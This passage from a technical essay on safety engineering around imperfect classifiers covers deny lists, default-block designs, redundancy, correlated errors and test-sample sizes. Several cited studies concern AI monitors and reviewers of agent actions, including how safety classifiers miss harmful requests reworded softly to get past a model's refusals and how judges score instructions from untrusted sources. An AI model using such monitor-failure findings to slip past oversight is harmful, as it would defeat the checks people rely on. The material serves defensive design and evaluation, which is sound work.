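The equivalent for the email agent is to ban all mail to unapproved recipients, whatever it contains. The guardrail then only has to check the address against a list. This is stricter than the company's policy, and a sales team that emails strangers all day couldn't work under it.

The company can also divide the condition and check part of it exactly. *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) does this for agents that pay for web resources through x402, a payment protocol for software. A filter searches for personal data in the text that accompanies each payment. On 2,000 synthetic records containing 875 items of personal data, fixed patterns found almost all the email addresses, bank account numbers, card numbers and US social security numbers, but none of the names. A trained model found 55% of the names. Stantchev had deliberately made them hard to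 find, placing many inside web addresses, where there is no grammar to help identify them. Exact patterns could still handle more than half of the items, leaving fewer for the classifier.

An exact condition can still be the wrong one. Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, analyse systems in which a learned model decides who may access data. A small verified program, the shield, overrules the model on requests that appear on a hand-written deny list. They prove that if the shield reads each request correctly, it refuses every request on the list and leaves the model's other decisions unchanged. The protection therefore depends on the list being complete, because the model grants as many of the unsafe requests missing from it as it would without the shield. If the shield sometimes misreads requests, the chance that it grants a listed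 request is at most the rate at which it fails to recognise listed requests. This is the same conditional guarantee as for a learned trigger.

Sarghaleh and Hazrati then examined how good such lists are. They took five public access policies, turned sentences such as "only X may do Y" into deny rules, and compared the rules with everything the full policy permits, checking up to 794,250 combinations. Of 23 rules that one of the authors wrote, 16 blocked something the policy allows. Three language models did little better, with 63 such rules out of 109. This usually happened because one section of a policy restricted access that another section granted. For example, a company might write "only payroll staff may receive salary slips" and forget that its audit policy lets an outside accountant receive them too. If enforced without checking, the lists would have withheld between 16% and 78% of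 the access the policies grant.

These errors are false alarms, but the audit also found 12 rules that covered no request. Similarly, a block-list rule with a misspelled domain would block no mail, legitimate or not. Both kinds of error are a good reason to test exact rules, but they don't weaken the case for using them. Sarghaleh and Hazrati could find every wrongful refusal by exhaustive comparison and remove the rules responsible, which nobody can do for a classifier that reads free text or camera images.

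### Require evidence that the action is safe

If the warehouse can't accept a stop for every pallet, the scanner can still stop the vehicle for any object by default, and the network can lift the stop if it identifies the object as a pallet. In the original design, the network endangers people whenever it fails to recognise them, whether because of an odd posture, fog or a crashed computer. In this design, the vehicle stays stopped if the network recognises nothing, and the dangerous error is labelling a person "pallet".

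If the network labels 99% of people "person", 0.9% "unknown" and 0.1% "pallet", the original design misses 1% of people and the reversed one misses 0.1%. If the network also labels 5% of pallets "unknown", the reversed design stops needlessly for those pallets. It misses fewer people only because the network can use the "unknown" label. If the network had to choose between "person" and "pallet", both designs would miss the same share of people, because every person it failed to recognise would be labelled "pallet".

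The permission should also cover only the part of the scanner's view that the pallet occupies. Otherwise, a person standing beside the pallet would lose the scanner's protection.

For the email agent, positive evidence could be a match with an approved template whose blanks hold only an order number and a delivery date. The guardrail checks the blanks with fixed patterns. If an email to an unapproved recipient doesn't match, the guardrail sends it to a human reviewer. If 20,000 of the company's million daily emails go to unapproved recipients and 95% of these fit a template, 1,000 are left to review. At a minute per email, that is about a day's work for two reviewers. Reviewers make mistakes too, but they see a manageable number of emails. The templates can't contain a free-text field, since somebody could write "the new hire in the Leeds office" in it.

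Blocking actions by default can make a poor reviewer look good. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested language models that review an agent's actions, such as refunds, before they take effect. The system carries out an action only if the reviewer returns a readable "allow". In one run, a small model had to set out its reasoning in a prescribed structure. None of the 80 forbidden actions went through, but the model had correctly refused only 22 of them. The software blocked the other 58 because it couldn't read the model's answers, and for the same reason only 10 of 80 lawful actions went through.

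When Jing and colleagues forced the model to produce readable answers, lawful completions rose to 71 and the model still let through no forbidden actions, but in repeated runs with readable answers it let through as many as six. Engineers measuring a reviewer's miss rate should therefore count only cases where it gave a usable answer. Otherwise, a programmer who later fixes a formatting bug could raise the miss rate without knowing it.

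### Limit what a miss can do

Halving the vehicle's speed from 2 to 1 metre per second cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter and gives people more time to move. If this raises the share of people who step clear when the vehicle fails to stop from 90% to 99%, the same injury target would allow 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour instead of 10⁻⁶. With 3 × 10⁻⁷ of that set aside for the controller and brakes, the network could miss 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ of the people the vehicle encounters, nearly 14 times the fraction allowed at 2 metres per second.

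The engineer needs evidence for the figure of 99 in a hundred, and general observations of the warehouse may not provide it. Workers step clear because they notice the vehicle, but a worker crouching behind a pallet may be unable to see the vehicle and may also be hard for the network to detect.

A soft bumper with a contact switch needs neither a classifier nor an alert worker, but it must compress by at least the stopping distance. With the same delay and brakes, this is practical at 0.3 metres per second, where the stopping distance is about 20 centimetres, but not at 1 metre per second, where it is a metre.

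For the email agent, the most useful limit is on what it can read. If its tools return only the record of the customer it is helping, an email the classifier misses exposes one customer. The agent cannot attach a database, so the stricter target for emails with a database attached, 2.7 misses in a million, no longer applies.

The payment rule also needs a limit on the total, because an agent capped at 1,000 a day for each recipient can still lose 50,000 in a day by paying fifty fraudulent ones. Stantchev's software also limits each payment and the total over any 24 hours. If the total limit is 5,000, the company can lose no more than that in any 24 hours, however badly the agent judges its recipients.

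### Back-ups, supervisors and voters

Clause 10.2 of TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) describes three ways to build a safer system around an AI component. Designers can use them separately or together. According to TR 5469, a robust architecture is preferable to improving the AI alone.

One option is a conventional back-up, in which a monitor watches the AI component and, if it detects a problem, hands control to a simpler controller or cuts the power. The monitor can check whether the inputs resemble the training data, whether the outputs stay within known limits, or whether the network's internal activity looks abnormal. It also has to switch early enough for the system to reach its safe state.

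When a person detector misses someone, the monitor has little to detect. The output is "clear" whether the aisle is empty or the detector has missed someone, and TR 5469 warns that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. A monitor might detect that fog has made every image unusual, but a grey coat beside a grey pallet may not look unusual.

A classifier's internal activity can hold more information than its output. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained small add-on models to estimate whether a safety classifier's verdict was wrong, using the classifier's internal state. Across three classifiers and two data sets, the add-ons recovered between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had missed. At those rates, a classifier that misses 1% of unsafe items would miss between 0.19% and 0.71% with an add-on. The change in the share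 of safe items blocked ranged from −5.3 to +7.0 percentage points. The add-ons also overturned some "unsafe" verdicts, which can create new misses. For a safety function, an engineer would keep only the corrections that lead to a block and accept more false alarms.

The second pattern is a supervisor, sometimes called a safety cage, which restricts what the AI can command. Examples are the payment cap and a speed limit that depends on the scanner's distance reading. For a moving machine, the limits have to allow for momentum, as a shield does. If the limits are too tight, the limiter determines everything the machine does, and the AI adds nothing.

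*Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* ("Safety architecture for AI components in production", Fraunhofer IKS, 2026) reports a test of such protections with Hitachi. A learned controller moved a simulated robot arm while a worker entered its space. Across 10,000 scenarios, each protective measure raised the share that ended safely, and using them all together raised it further. But the protections sometimes intervened when the controller would have finished the task safely, so the arm completed fewer tasks.

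A supervisor removes the dependence on a classifier only if its own inputs don't come from one.

In the third pattern, several models classify the same case and a voter combines their outputs. TR 5469 recommends building the models with different teams, labelling rules, training data and kinds of sensor. For a protective stop, the natural rule is to let any one model trigger it. The benefit depends on how often all the models miss the same person.

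### What a second channel is worth

Reliability engineers have long had this problem with hardware. They estimate the share of failures that have a common cause, such as overheating, and so disable both channels at once. They call this share the beta factor and write it β, the same letter that Ray uses for the miss rate. For two channels, either of which can stop the machine, a common approximation is

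PFDavg ≈ ((1 − β)λ*T*)²/3 + βλ*T*/2.

The first term covers independent failures. At time *t* after the last proof test, the probability that a given channel has failed independently is about (1 − β)λ*t*. The probability that both have failed is the square of that, and the average of *t*² over the test interval *T* is *T*²/3. The second term treats common-cause failures as failures of a single channel.

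Suppose a function uses two of the sensors described earlier, each with 2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous undetected failures per hour and a yearly test. With a β of 5%, separate failures contribute about 9 × 10⁻⁷ to the average probability of failure on demand, and common causes contribute 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, or 98% of the total of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. The second sensor makes the function about 20 times less likely to fail than it would be with one. If all the failures were independent, it would be over 800 times less likely to fail.

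Classifiers don't wear out between tests, but their misses can overlap in the same way. If two networks each miss 1% of people, the share that both miss can be anything from zero, if they never miss the same person, to 1%, if they always do. If the misses are independent, it is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. If even a tenth of each network's misses have a shared cause and the rest are independent, it is 0.1% + (0.9%)², or about 0.11%, which is about eleven times the rate for fully independent misses.

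The vehicle's target is just as sensitive to overlap between the scanner's misses and the network's. If the scanner misses 11% rather than 1% of the people the network misses, the network's permitted miss rate falls from 7 × 10⁻⁶ to about 6.4 × 10⁻⁷.

False alarms go the other way. Suppose that each classifier also has a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Arrangement | Misses | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
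| One classifier | 1% | 1% |
| Either may trigger, errors independent | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Either may trigger, a tenth of errors shared | 0.11% | 1.89% |
| Both must trigger, errors independent | 1.99% | 0.01% |

At the company that sends a million emails a day, a second classifier would raise the number of harmless emails blocked from about 10,000 to nearly 20,000, and the number of reviewers from 21 to 41.

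A rule that any one classifier can trigger works worst when the classifiers share their misses but not their false alarms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of two filters that can't read Telugu written in Latin letters, which will both let it through whatever their miss rates are in English. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), five language models searched computer records for signs of an attack and produced 37 distinct false alarms between them. Only one came from more than one model, so a rule that let any model raise the alarm would have produced all 37.

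*Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) reports missed cases and false alarms for four models that detect signs of bad practice in the scripts that automate software builds. All four models missed the same 167 of the 855 real cases, or about a fifth. When a flag from any one model was enough, there were 261 false alarms. Requiring all four to agree cut the false alarms to 28, but the models then caught only 88 of the real cases.

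A pair of classifiers should be compared with a single one at the same false-alarm rate, because a single classifier also catches more if the operator loosens its threshold. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) compares seven safety classifiers on 344 harmful requests that a language model refused when they were blunt but answered when they were worded more softly. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best single classifier missed 153. The best pair missed 108, but its false-alarm rate was 1.8%, and at that rate the best single classifier would have missed 116.

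When Karne held each pair to the same 1% in total, letting either classifier trigger the rule never beat using the best single classifier. Averaging the two classifiers' scores beat it for one pair out of 21. All seven classifiers together missed 184, more than the best one alone. The company should therefore try a looser threshold on its existing classifier before it buys another.

Adding a second reviewer can also block many lawful requests when the first is already good. In another test by Jing and colleagues, one model reviewed 1,215 access requests. It wrongly approved one and wrongly refused 10 of the 767 lawful ones. Requiring a second reviewer's approval as well prevented the wrong approval but blocked another 171 lawful requests. That might be worthwhile if a wrong approval could release a customer database, but few companies would tolerate it for ordinary requests.

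### Whether separate detectors fail separately

Software engineers once hoped that separately written programs would fail independently, so that several ordinary programs could be combined into one highly reliable system. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random test cases and checked the results against those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

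Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, more than one program failed. If the failures had been independent, the reported statistics imply that this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees. More than one programmer left out the 180-degree case. One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different programmers make the same mistakes there.

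Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications, and said that several versions could still be more reliable than one, though less reliable than if their failures were independent.

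Varying difficulty can produce this effect even if two detectors have nothing in common. Suppose 1% of the people in the warehouse are crouching, and each of two networks misses 60% of them but only 0.4% of everyone else. Each network then misses about 1% of people overall. If their errors are independent within each group, both miss the same 36% of the crouching people, or 0.36% of everyone. That is 36 times the 0.01% the engineer would get by multiplying the two overall miss rates.

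Recent measurements on language models show strong overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independence predicts fewer than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For *k* models with an average correlation of φ, the number of independent models that would carry as much information is

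*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

which comes to 2.18 for the nine. However many models somebody adds at that correlation, the number can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

If two classifiers each missed 1% of cases, and their misses were as correlated as the errors of Kohli's models, about 0.4% of cases would get past both. This is only an illustration, since Kohli's models were wrong on about a third of the items, and rarer errors may overlap more or less than theirs did.

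Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that those from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. This differs slightly from a joint miss, because a yes-or-no trigger has only one wrong answer to a demand, but it suggests that the models share misconceptions.

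*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models used as judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The models still shared errors when they differed in model family, prompt style or training seed.

Voting doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was correct on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. If any one model can fire a safety trigger, the trigger can catch cases that only one model identifies, but it will also fire on every model's false alarms.

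An engineer can't avoid a large test by assuming that two detectors miss independently. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify this assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Showing directly that two detectors almost never miss together requires testing the pair on as many demands as a single detector with the same target failure rate would need.

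### A driverless freight train

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, reached a SIL 3 failure rate by combining imperfect detectors. Their system uses three camera modules to detect obstacles in front of a driverless freight train. Each module has two channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track.

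They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If the two channels are independent, a module misses 0.04², or 0.0016. With two demands a day and three independent modules, the rate of undetected obstacles is

(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

This is almost 300 times lower than their target of 10⁻⁷. (They give the rate for a single module as 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Their own inputs make it 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, but this doesn't affect the final figure.)

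The arithmetic is correct, but it requires six camera channels to be independent. If a share *c* of each module's misses is common to all three modules, the rate is at least (2/24) × 0.0016 × *c*, which exceeds the target once *c* is above 0.075%, or about one miss in 1,300. At the 5% assumed for the hardware channels, the rate would be about 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, in the SIL 1 band.

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test of independence between a module's two channels. For each image, they identify the pixels that led each channel to its answer, then use a standard statistical test to see whether the two sets of pixels are related. This could reveal channels that work in a similar way, but it doesn't test whether they miss the same obstacles. One channel might rely on an obstacle's outline and the other on its texture, and both could fail on a brown log lying across brown sleepers. Counting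 the obstacles that both channels miss would be a direct test of shared failures.

The study also treats bad weather separately, on the assumption that at least one channel will recognise fog, snow or a sandstorm from its images and stop the train. That is plausible for dense fog, but in light fog the cameras might still produce normal-looking images that don't show distant obstacles.

Even if the channels were independent, the calculation wouldn't satisfy existing railway standards. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that EN 50129, the standard for railway signalling electronics, accepts this use of redundancy only for random hardware faults. They instead use ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that allows the failure model to include errors left over from training.

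*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), a longer technical report, describes the rest of the train. Conventional software handles everything except perception, and the existing signalling system still decides which track the train may enter. The report covers only speeds up to 120 kilometres per hour, because nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera detection on faster trains. These restrictions are more convincing than the hazard rate, because they reduce what the cameras have to do, whether or not the cameras' errors are independent.

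Gleirscher and colleagues also suggest adding radar and laser sensors. There is more reason to expect separate failures from sensors that use different physical principles than from classifiers that differ only in their training runs. The warehouse vehicle's camera and laser scanner already differ in this way, but the same conditions can still cause trouble for both, such as very dark clothing in a dim aisle.

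The engineer should therefore test the scanner on people whom the network misses. The scanner would have to detect all of about 300 such people to support the claim that it catches 99% of them. If the network misses one person in 10,000, collecting that many misses would take about three million ordinary encounters. The engineer would have to stage difficult cases instead, and explain why they resemble the real ones.

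For the email agent, a second language model is a weak choice of second detector because both models could easily overlook a name when the sentence around it is unusual. Two products with different names may even contain the same model. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), the personal-data tool Presidio by default uses another tool, spaCy, to find names, so a company that runs both may be checking names twice with the same kind of model. A better second detector would search each email for every name in the company's customer database. It would miss "the new hire in the Leeds office" and stop emails that use "grace" or "will" as ordinary words, but it wouldn't overlook a listed name because of an unusual sentence.

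## Measuring the miss rate and the confidence in it

Good design allows the classifier a higher miss rate, but someone still has to show that the classifier stays within the limit. This means collecting demands, counting how many the classifier misses, and calculating how high the true miss rate could be given that count. The calculation is short, but finding enough demands that resemble those in service and labeling them correctly is much harder.

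### The test procedure

The engineer first defines the condition precisely enough for two people to agree on whether a case meets it. For the vehicle, a demand might be any encounter in which part of a person enters the vehicle's path within 7 metres. A miss is a demand in which the network doesn't report the person in time for the vehicle to stop.

The classifier must also have access to whatever determines the right answer. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of agent actions. Both actions in a pair had the same wording, but in one the instruction came from the user and in the other from an untrusted source, which made it a violation. A 7-billion-parameter model gave the violation the higher risk score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and tied on the other 108. A classifier that isn't given the source has to score both actions in a pair the same, however good the model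 is.

Next, the engineer samples real demands, has people label them, and freezes everything that affects the output, including the model, the prompt and the threshold. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper from a working group of aviation, rail and car companies, likewise covers only systems that finish learning before they enter service. The engineer then runs the classifier on the sample, counts the misses and computes an upper bound on the miss rate.

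The engineer should set the sample size and the pass mark before the test. A classifier whose miss rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. If the developer retests it on a new sample after each failure, it has a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

### How many demands to test

Suppose the classifier misses each demand independently with probability *p*. The chance that it misses none of *n* demands is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The engineer wants this chance to be at most α when *p* is at the limit, so that an unacceptable classifier rarely passes. (This α is the permitted chance of a wrong pass, not the false-alarm rate.) Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(1/α)/(−ln(1 − *p*)), and for small *p* the denominator is almost exactly *p*. Hence

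*n* ≈ ln(1/α)/*p*.

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3, so the number of demands the engineer needs to test without a miss is about three divided by the allowed miss rate. The email agent's classifier may miss at most one violating email in 36,500, so it needs to catch about 109,000 in a row. The vehicle's network, as the only detector, may miss at most one person in ten million, so it needs about 30 million encounters with people without a miss.

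If the classifier does miss some demands, the sample has to be larger.

| Misses in the test | Demands needed, as a multiple of 1/*p* | Violating emails | Vehicle encounters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00 | 109,000 | 30 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 173,000 | 47 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 230,000 | 63 million |
| 10 | 16.96 | 619,000 | 170 million |

If the company tests 109,000 emails and finds one miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is one in 23,000 and the classifier fails, even though the observed rate is a third of the limit. These figures closely approximate the exact Clopper-Pearson bound. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the exact bound in a study of automatic braking because its true confidence level never falls below the stated one.

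A test that allows no misses is also hard for developers to pass. To have a 90% chance of passing, the classifier's true miss rate must be about 28 times lower than the limit. If the test allows ten misses, the rate only needs to be 2.4 times lower, but the test needs nearly six times as many demands.

At ten encounters an hour, a vehicle has 40,000 encounters in a working year, so a fleet of fifty would need 15 years to reach 30 million. With the scanner and the fences, the limit was 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, which requires only about 86,000 encounters. The same fleet would reach that number in 11 weeks, even at two encounters an hour. During the trial, the scanner can stop the vehicle for any object while the computer only records what the network would have done.

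Testing may be infeasible for demands that are rare but serious. The company wanted its classifier to miss at most 2.7 of every million emails with a customer database attached. Testing for that rate would take 1.1 million such emails, which would take 3,000 years to collect at one a day. This is another reason to limit what the agent can read.

### Where the demands come from

Only one in 10,000 of the company's emails violates the rule, so its staff would have to read about 1.1 billion randomly sampled emails to find 109,000 that do. If they took the violating emails from blocked mail instead, the test would find no misses, however many the classifier lets through, because the classifier had already caught all of those emails. Using a second classifier to find candidates only partly solves the problem, because both classifiers may miss the same emails.

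The company will probably have to write many of the violating emails itself, for example by putting real customer details into ordinary messages. This lets it make the test set as large as its budget allows, but the miss rate it measures is for emails written by its staff, and the agent may phrase violating emails differently.

Image collections have a similar problem. According to *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, curators usually choose some categories and fill each with images that are easy to obtain. Survey researchers call this quota sampling, and it gives reliable estimates only under assumptions that are difficult to check, such as nearly random selection within each category. As evidence of the danger, the paper cites classifiers that did much worse on new test sets, even though other researchers had built those sets the same way as the originals.

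The paper allows that a complete record can serve as a random sample. Its example is every X-ray taken at one hospital in a year, which represents later X-rays there if they change little from year to year. A warehouse can build a similar record by recording every encounter. The laser scanner should start each recording, because if the network started them, the people it missed would never appear in the data. The paper concludes that held-out test sets have little statistical foundation. That seems too strong for a single warehouse with complete records, but fair for a manufacturer that sells the detector to warehouses it has never seen.

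Repeated encounters with the same people also provide less evidence than the same number of encounters with different people. Suppose fifty people work in the warehouse and each meets a vehicle 600,000 times. The test then covers 30 million encounters, but only fifty people's bodies, gaits and clothes. If the network always misses a certain kind of person, such as someone in a wheelchair, and none of the fifty is of that kind, the test will not reveal the problem. Even if the fifty are a random sample of future workers and the test has no misses, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of future workers the network always misses is 5.8%.

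### Wrong labels

People who label a hundred thousand emails will make mistakes, probably on more than one email in 36,500. If they mislabel one in a thousand, about 109 of the 109,000 emails labelled as violations are harmless. A perfect classifier would pass these emails, and the test would count them as misses. The company can correct this by having a second person check every apparent miss.

Violating emails that the labellers marked as harmless are a bigger problem. Suppose there are also about 109 of these, and the classifier misses them all, which is plausible if they are as hard for a model to recognise as for a person. The test doesn't count them as demands, so the classifier gets a perfect score, although its true miss rate is about 0.1%, 36 times the limit. Checking the apparent misses won't help because there are none. The company has to check a sample of the emails that both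 the labellers and the classifier passed, which is slow because nearly all of them are harmless.

Staged tests avoid much of this uncertainty about labels. If an engineer sends somebody to crouch behind a pallet, nobody needs to work out from an image whether a person was there. Similarly, a company that puts a customer's details in a test email knows whose details they are.

Sometimes the labels follow a different definition from the one the classifier applies. In the main data set Ray used, the label depended on where an instruction came from, but the judges rated its risk from the text alone. Judges from seven companies agreed with each other more than with the labels. This suggests that some of the labelled violations didn't look risky out of context, although Ray notes that the judges may also share blind spots.

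### Rates too low to test

In their paper on life-critical software, Butler and Finelli made the classic case that testing can't establish very low failure rates. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the formula requires three billion hours without a failure, which would take 34 years even with 10,000 copies running day and night. The vehicle's limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour requires a thousandth as many hours, so a manufacturer with 5,000 trucks in service could complete the test in eight weeks. After a change to the network, the manufacturer could test the new version on the recorded encounters, but only if the developers hadn't used them to improve it.

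Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. Suppose an assessor initially considers every miss rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After *n* demands without a miss, the chance that the next *m* also pass without one is

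(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

When *m* equals *n*, this probability is about one half, so after a faultless test, the odds of an equally long faultless period in service are about even. To be much more confident, the assessor needs either a much longer test or good reasons, before testing starts, to expect a low miss rate.

With conservative Bayesian methods, the assessor states only part of that initial belief and assumes the worst about the rest. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure, given the range of beliefs consistent with the part stated.

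Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the classifier's miss rate is practically zero and has no view on what it is otherwise. After *n* faultless demands, the worst case is that the other 50% is all on a single miss rate of about 0.88/*n*, because a lower rate would cause fewer misses in service and the test would probably have exposed a higher one. The chance of another *n* faultless demands is then 83%. This worst-case chance is 97% if the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the miss rate is practically zero, 48% with 10% confidence, and zero with no confidence.

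The method is useful because it shows how much of the conclusion comes from the test and how much from prior confidence. High prior confidence may be reasonable for a short program that engineers have proved correct, but even 10% seems hard to justify for a network that recognises people.

Simulation produces demands quickly. If a simulated encounter takes ten seconds of computing, a thousand computers can run 30 million in under four days. Simulation is a good way to find failures and test the braking logic, but the resulting bound on the miss rate applies only to simulated people. To show that the network misses real people equally rarely, the engineer would need a real test as large as the one the simulation was meant to replace.

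Staging rare cases can save a lot of time. If 1% of the people in the warehouse are crouching, 86,000 ordinary encounters include about 860 with someone crouching. An engineer can stage 860 such encounters in a few days and learn about as much about crouching people. To combine this result with those for other groups, the engineer weights each group by its share of real encounters, so the weight for crouching people triples if they turn out to be 3% of encounters instead of 1%. The other 99% of encounters still need about 85,000 tests, unless the engineer has another reason to believe that the network rarely misses the people in them.

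### From single frames to whole encounters

Developers usually measure a network's miss rate on single images, or frames, because they have many more frames than encounters. The miss rate per encounter also depends on how often the network misses the same person in several frames. Suppose the camera takes ten frames of a person before it is too late to brake, the network misses the person in each frame with probability 1%, and one detection is enough to stop the vehicle. The chance of missing the person in all ten frames is 10⁻²⁰ if the misses are independent, but 1% if the network misses the same people in every frame.

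The general bounds that Ray uses for several judges also apply to frames. The probability that several events all occur is at most the probability of the least likely one, and here it can be as low as zero. An engineer who knows only the miss rate per frame therefore can't claim a miss rate below 1% per encounter.

Recorded sequences can show how often one miss follows another. If, after a miss, the network also misses the next frame 90% of the time, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.4%. The true chance may be higher, because a person the network has already missed five times is more likely than most to be hard to detect, for example because they are wearing a grey coat beside a grey pallet. The chance of a sixth miss may then be well above 90%. Measuring the miss rate over whole encounters instead of individual frames avoids this problem.

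### A model of the whole loop

In some systems, one wrong reading does no harm but a series does, because each action changes what the camera sees next. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading, and a controller then steers it left, right or straight ahead. The system fails if the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the line or its heading is off by more than 35 degrees.

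Păsăreanu and colleagues replace the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They sort the positions into five groups and the headings into three, then run the network on 11,108 labelled images. For each true group, they count how often the network predicts each of the possible groups. These counts form a confusion matrix, shown here for headings:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
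| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The percentages are used as the probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. At every step, the model draws a reading at random from the row for the true state, applies the controller's rule and moves the aircraft. A program called a model checker then computes the probability of reaching a failure.

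One route to failure can be traced by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. With probability 27%, the controller turns it right, mostly because the network misclassifies the heading as "left" and the controller corrects for this. The aircraft is now right of the line and heading right. With probability 3.7%, the next readings make the controller turn it right again, which takes the heading past the limit. The chance of failing this way in the first two steps is therefore about 1%.

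The calculation also shows which errors matter, whereas a single accuracy figure would count them all equally. The classifier's most common error in the table is reading "straight" as "left", but the aircraft usually recovers from it. Reading "right" as "left" is about a tenth as common, but it can make the controller turn an aircraft that is already heading right further right.

For the warehouse, the table would give the probability of detecting a person at each distance, and the rest of the model would describe the vehicle's speed, delay and brakes. The engineer could then compute how often the vehicle fails to stop in time.

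Two of the study's assumptions would matter a great deal there. First, the model draws a fresh reading at every step, so it treats errors in successive images as independent given the aircraft's true state. It therefore can't represent a person whom the network misses in every frame, unless the engineer makes "hard to see" part of the state. Second, the images must be a representative sample of conditions that don't change. Păsăreanu and colleagues state this second assumption and leave relaxing it to future research.

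They also calculate confidence intervals for the failure probability, but only for runs of up to four steps, because longer ones took more than two hours to compute. To reach four steps, they left out errors that never occurred in the data. The network never classified "left" as "right" in 2,101 images, but at 95% confidence the rate of that error could still be as high as 0.14%. Including such errors in the calculation for a shorter run hardly changed the interval, probably because more common errors accounted for most of the risk. With a limit as low as 10⁻⁷, unobserved errors could account for nearly all of the risk.

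Cleaveland and colleagues deal with the uncertainty in the table more thoroughly. In their example of a car braking for a stationary obstacle, they divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and compute an exact confidence interval for the detection probability in each. To be 95% confident in all the intervals at once, they divide the permitted 5% error among the bins, so with ten bins each interval has 99.5% confidence. They then widen each interval to allow for changes in the detection probability within the bin. The model checker uses whichever values in these intervals give the worst result.

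They tested the method in a driving simulator, using a standard object detector and 181,000 labelled images. In 500 separate runs, the car crashed 330 times. For every bin width they tried, the calculated range contained the car's chance of avoiding a crash, as estimated from these runs. A model that used the plain percentages, without confidence intervals, never produced a range that contained it. However, the method's range is wide when the bins are wide, and the guarantee holds only if the added margin covers the real change within each bin.

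*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second assumption. The researchers argue that guarantees are too narrow when they depend on one known distribution of inputs or on fixed error bounds. Their approach links the model used for verification to separate tests of the network on data. They evaluated it only on an artificial example and a standard control problem called mountain car, so its value for a real vehicle has not yet been shown. Scarbro and Mangal's shield applies the same idea of estimated ranges during operation, keeping the vehicle still if the aisle might not be clear.

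### Choosing the threshold from data

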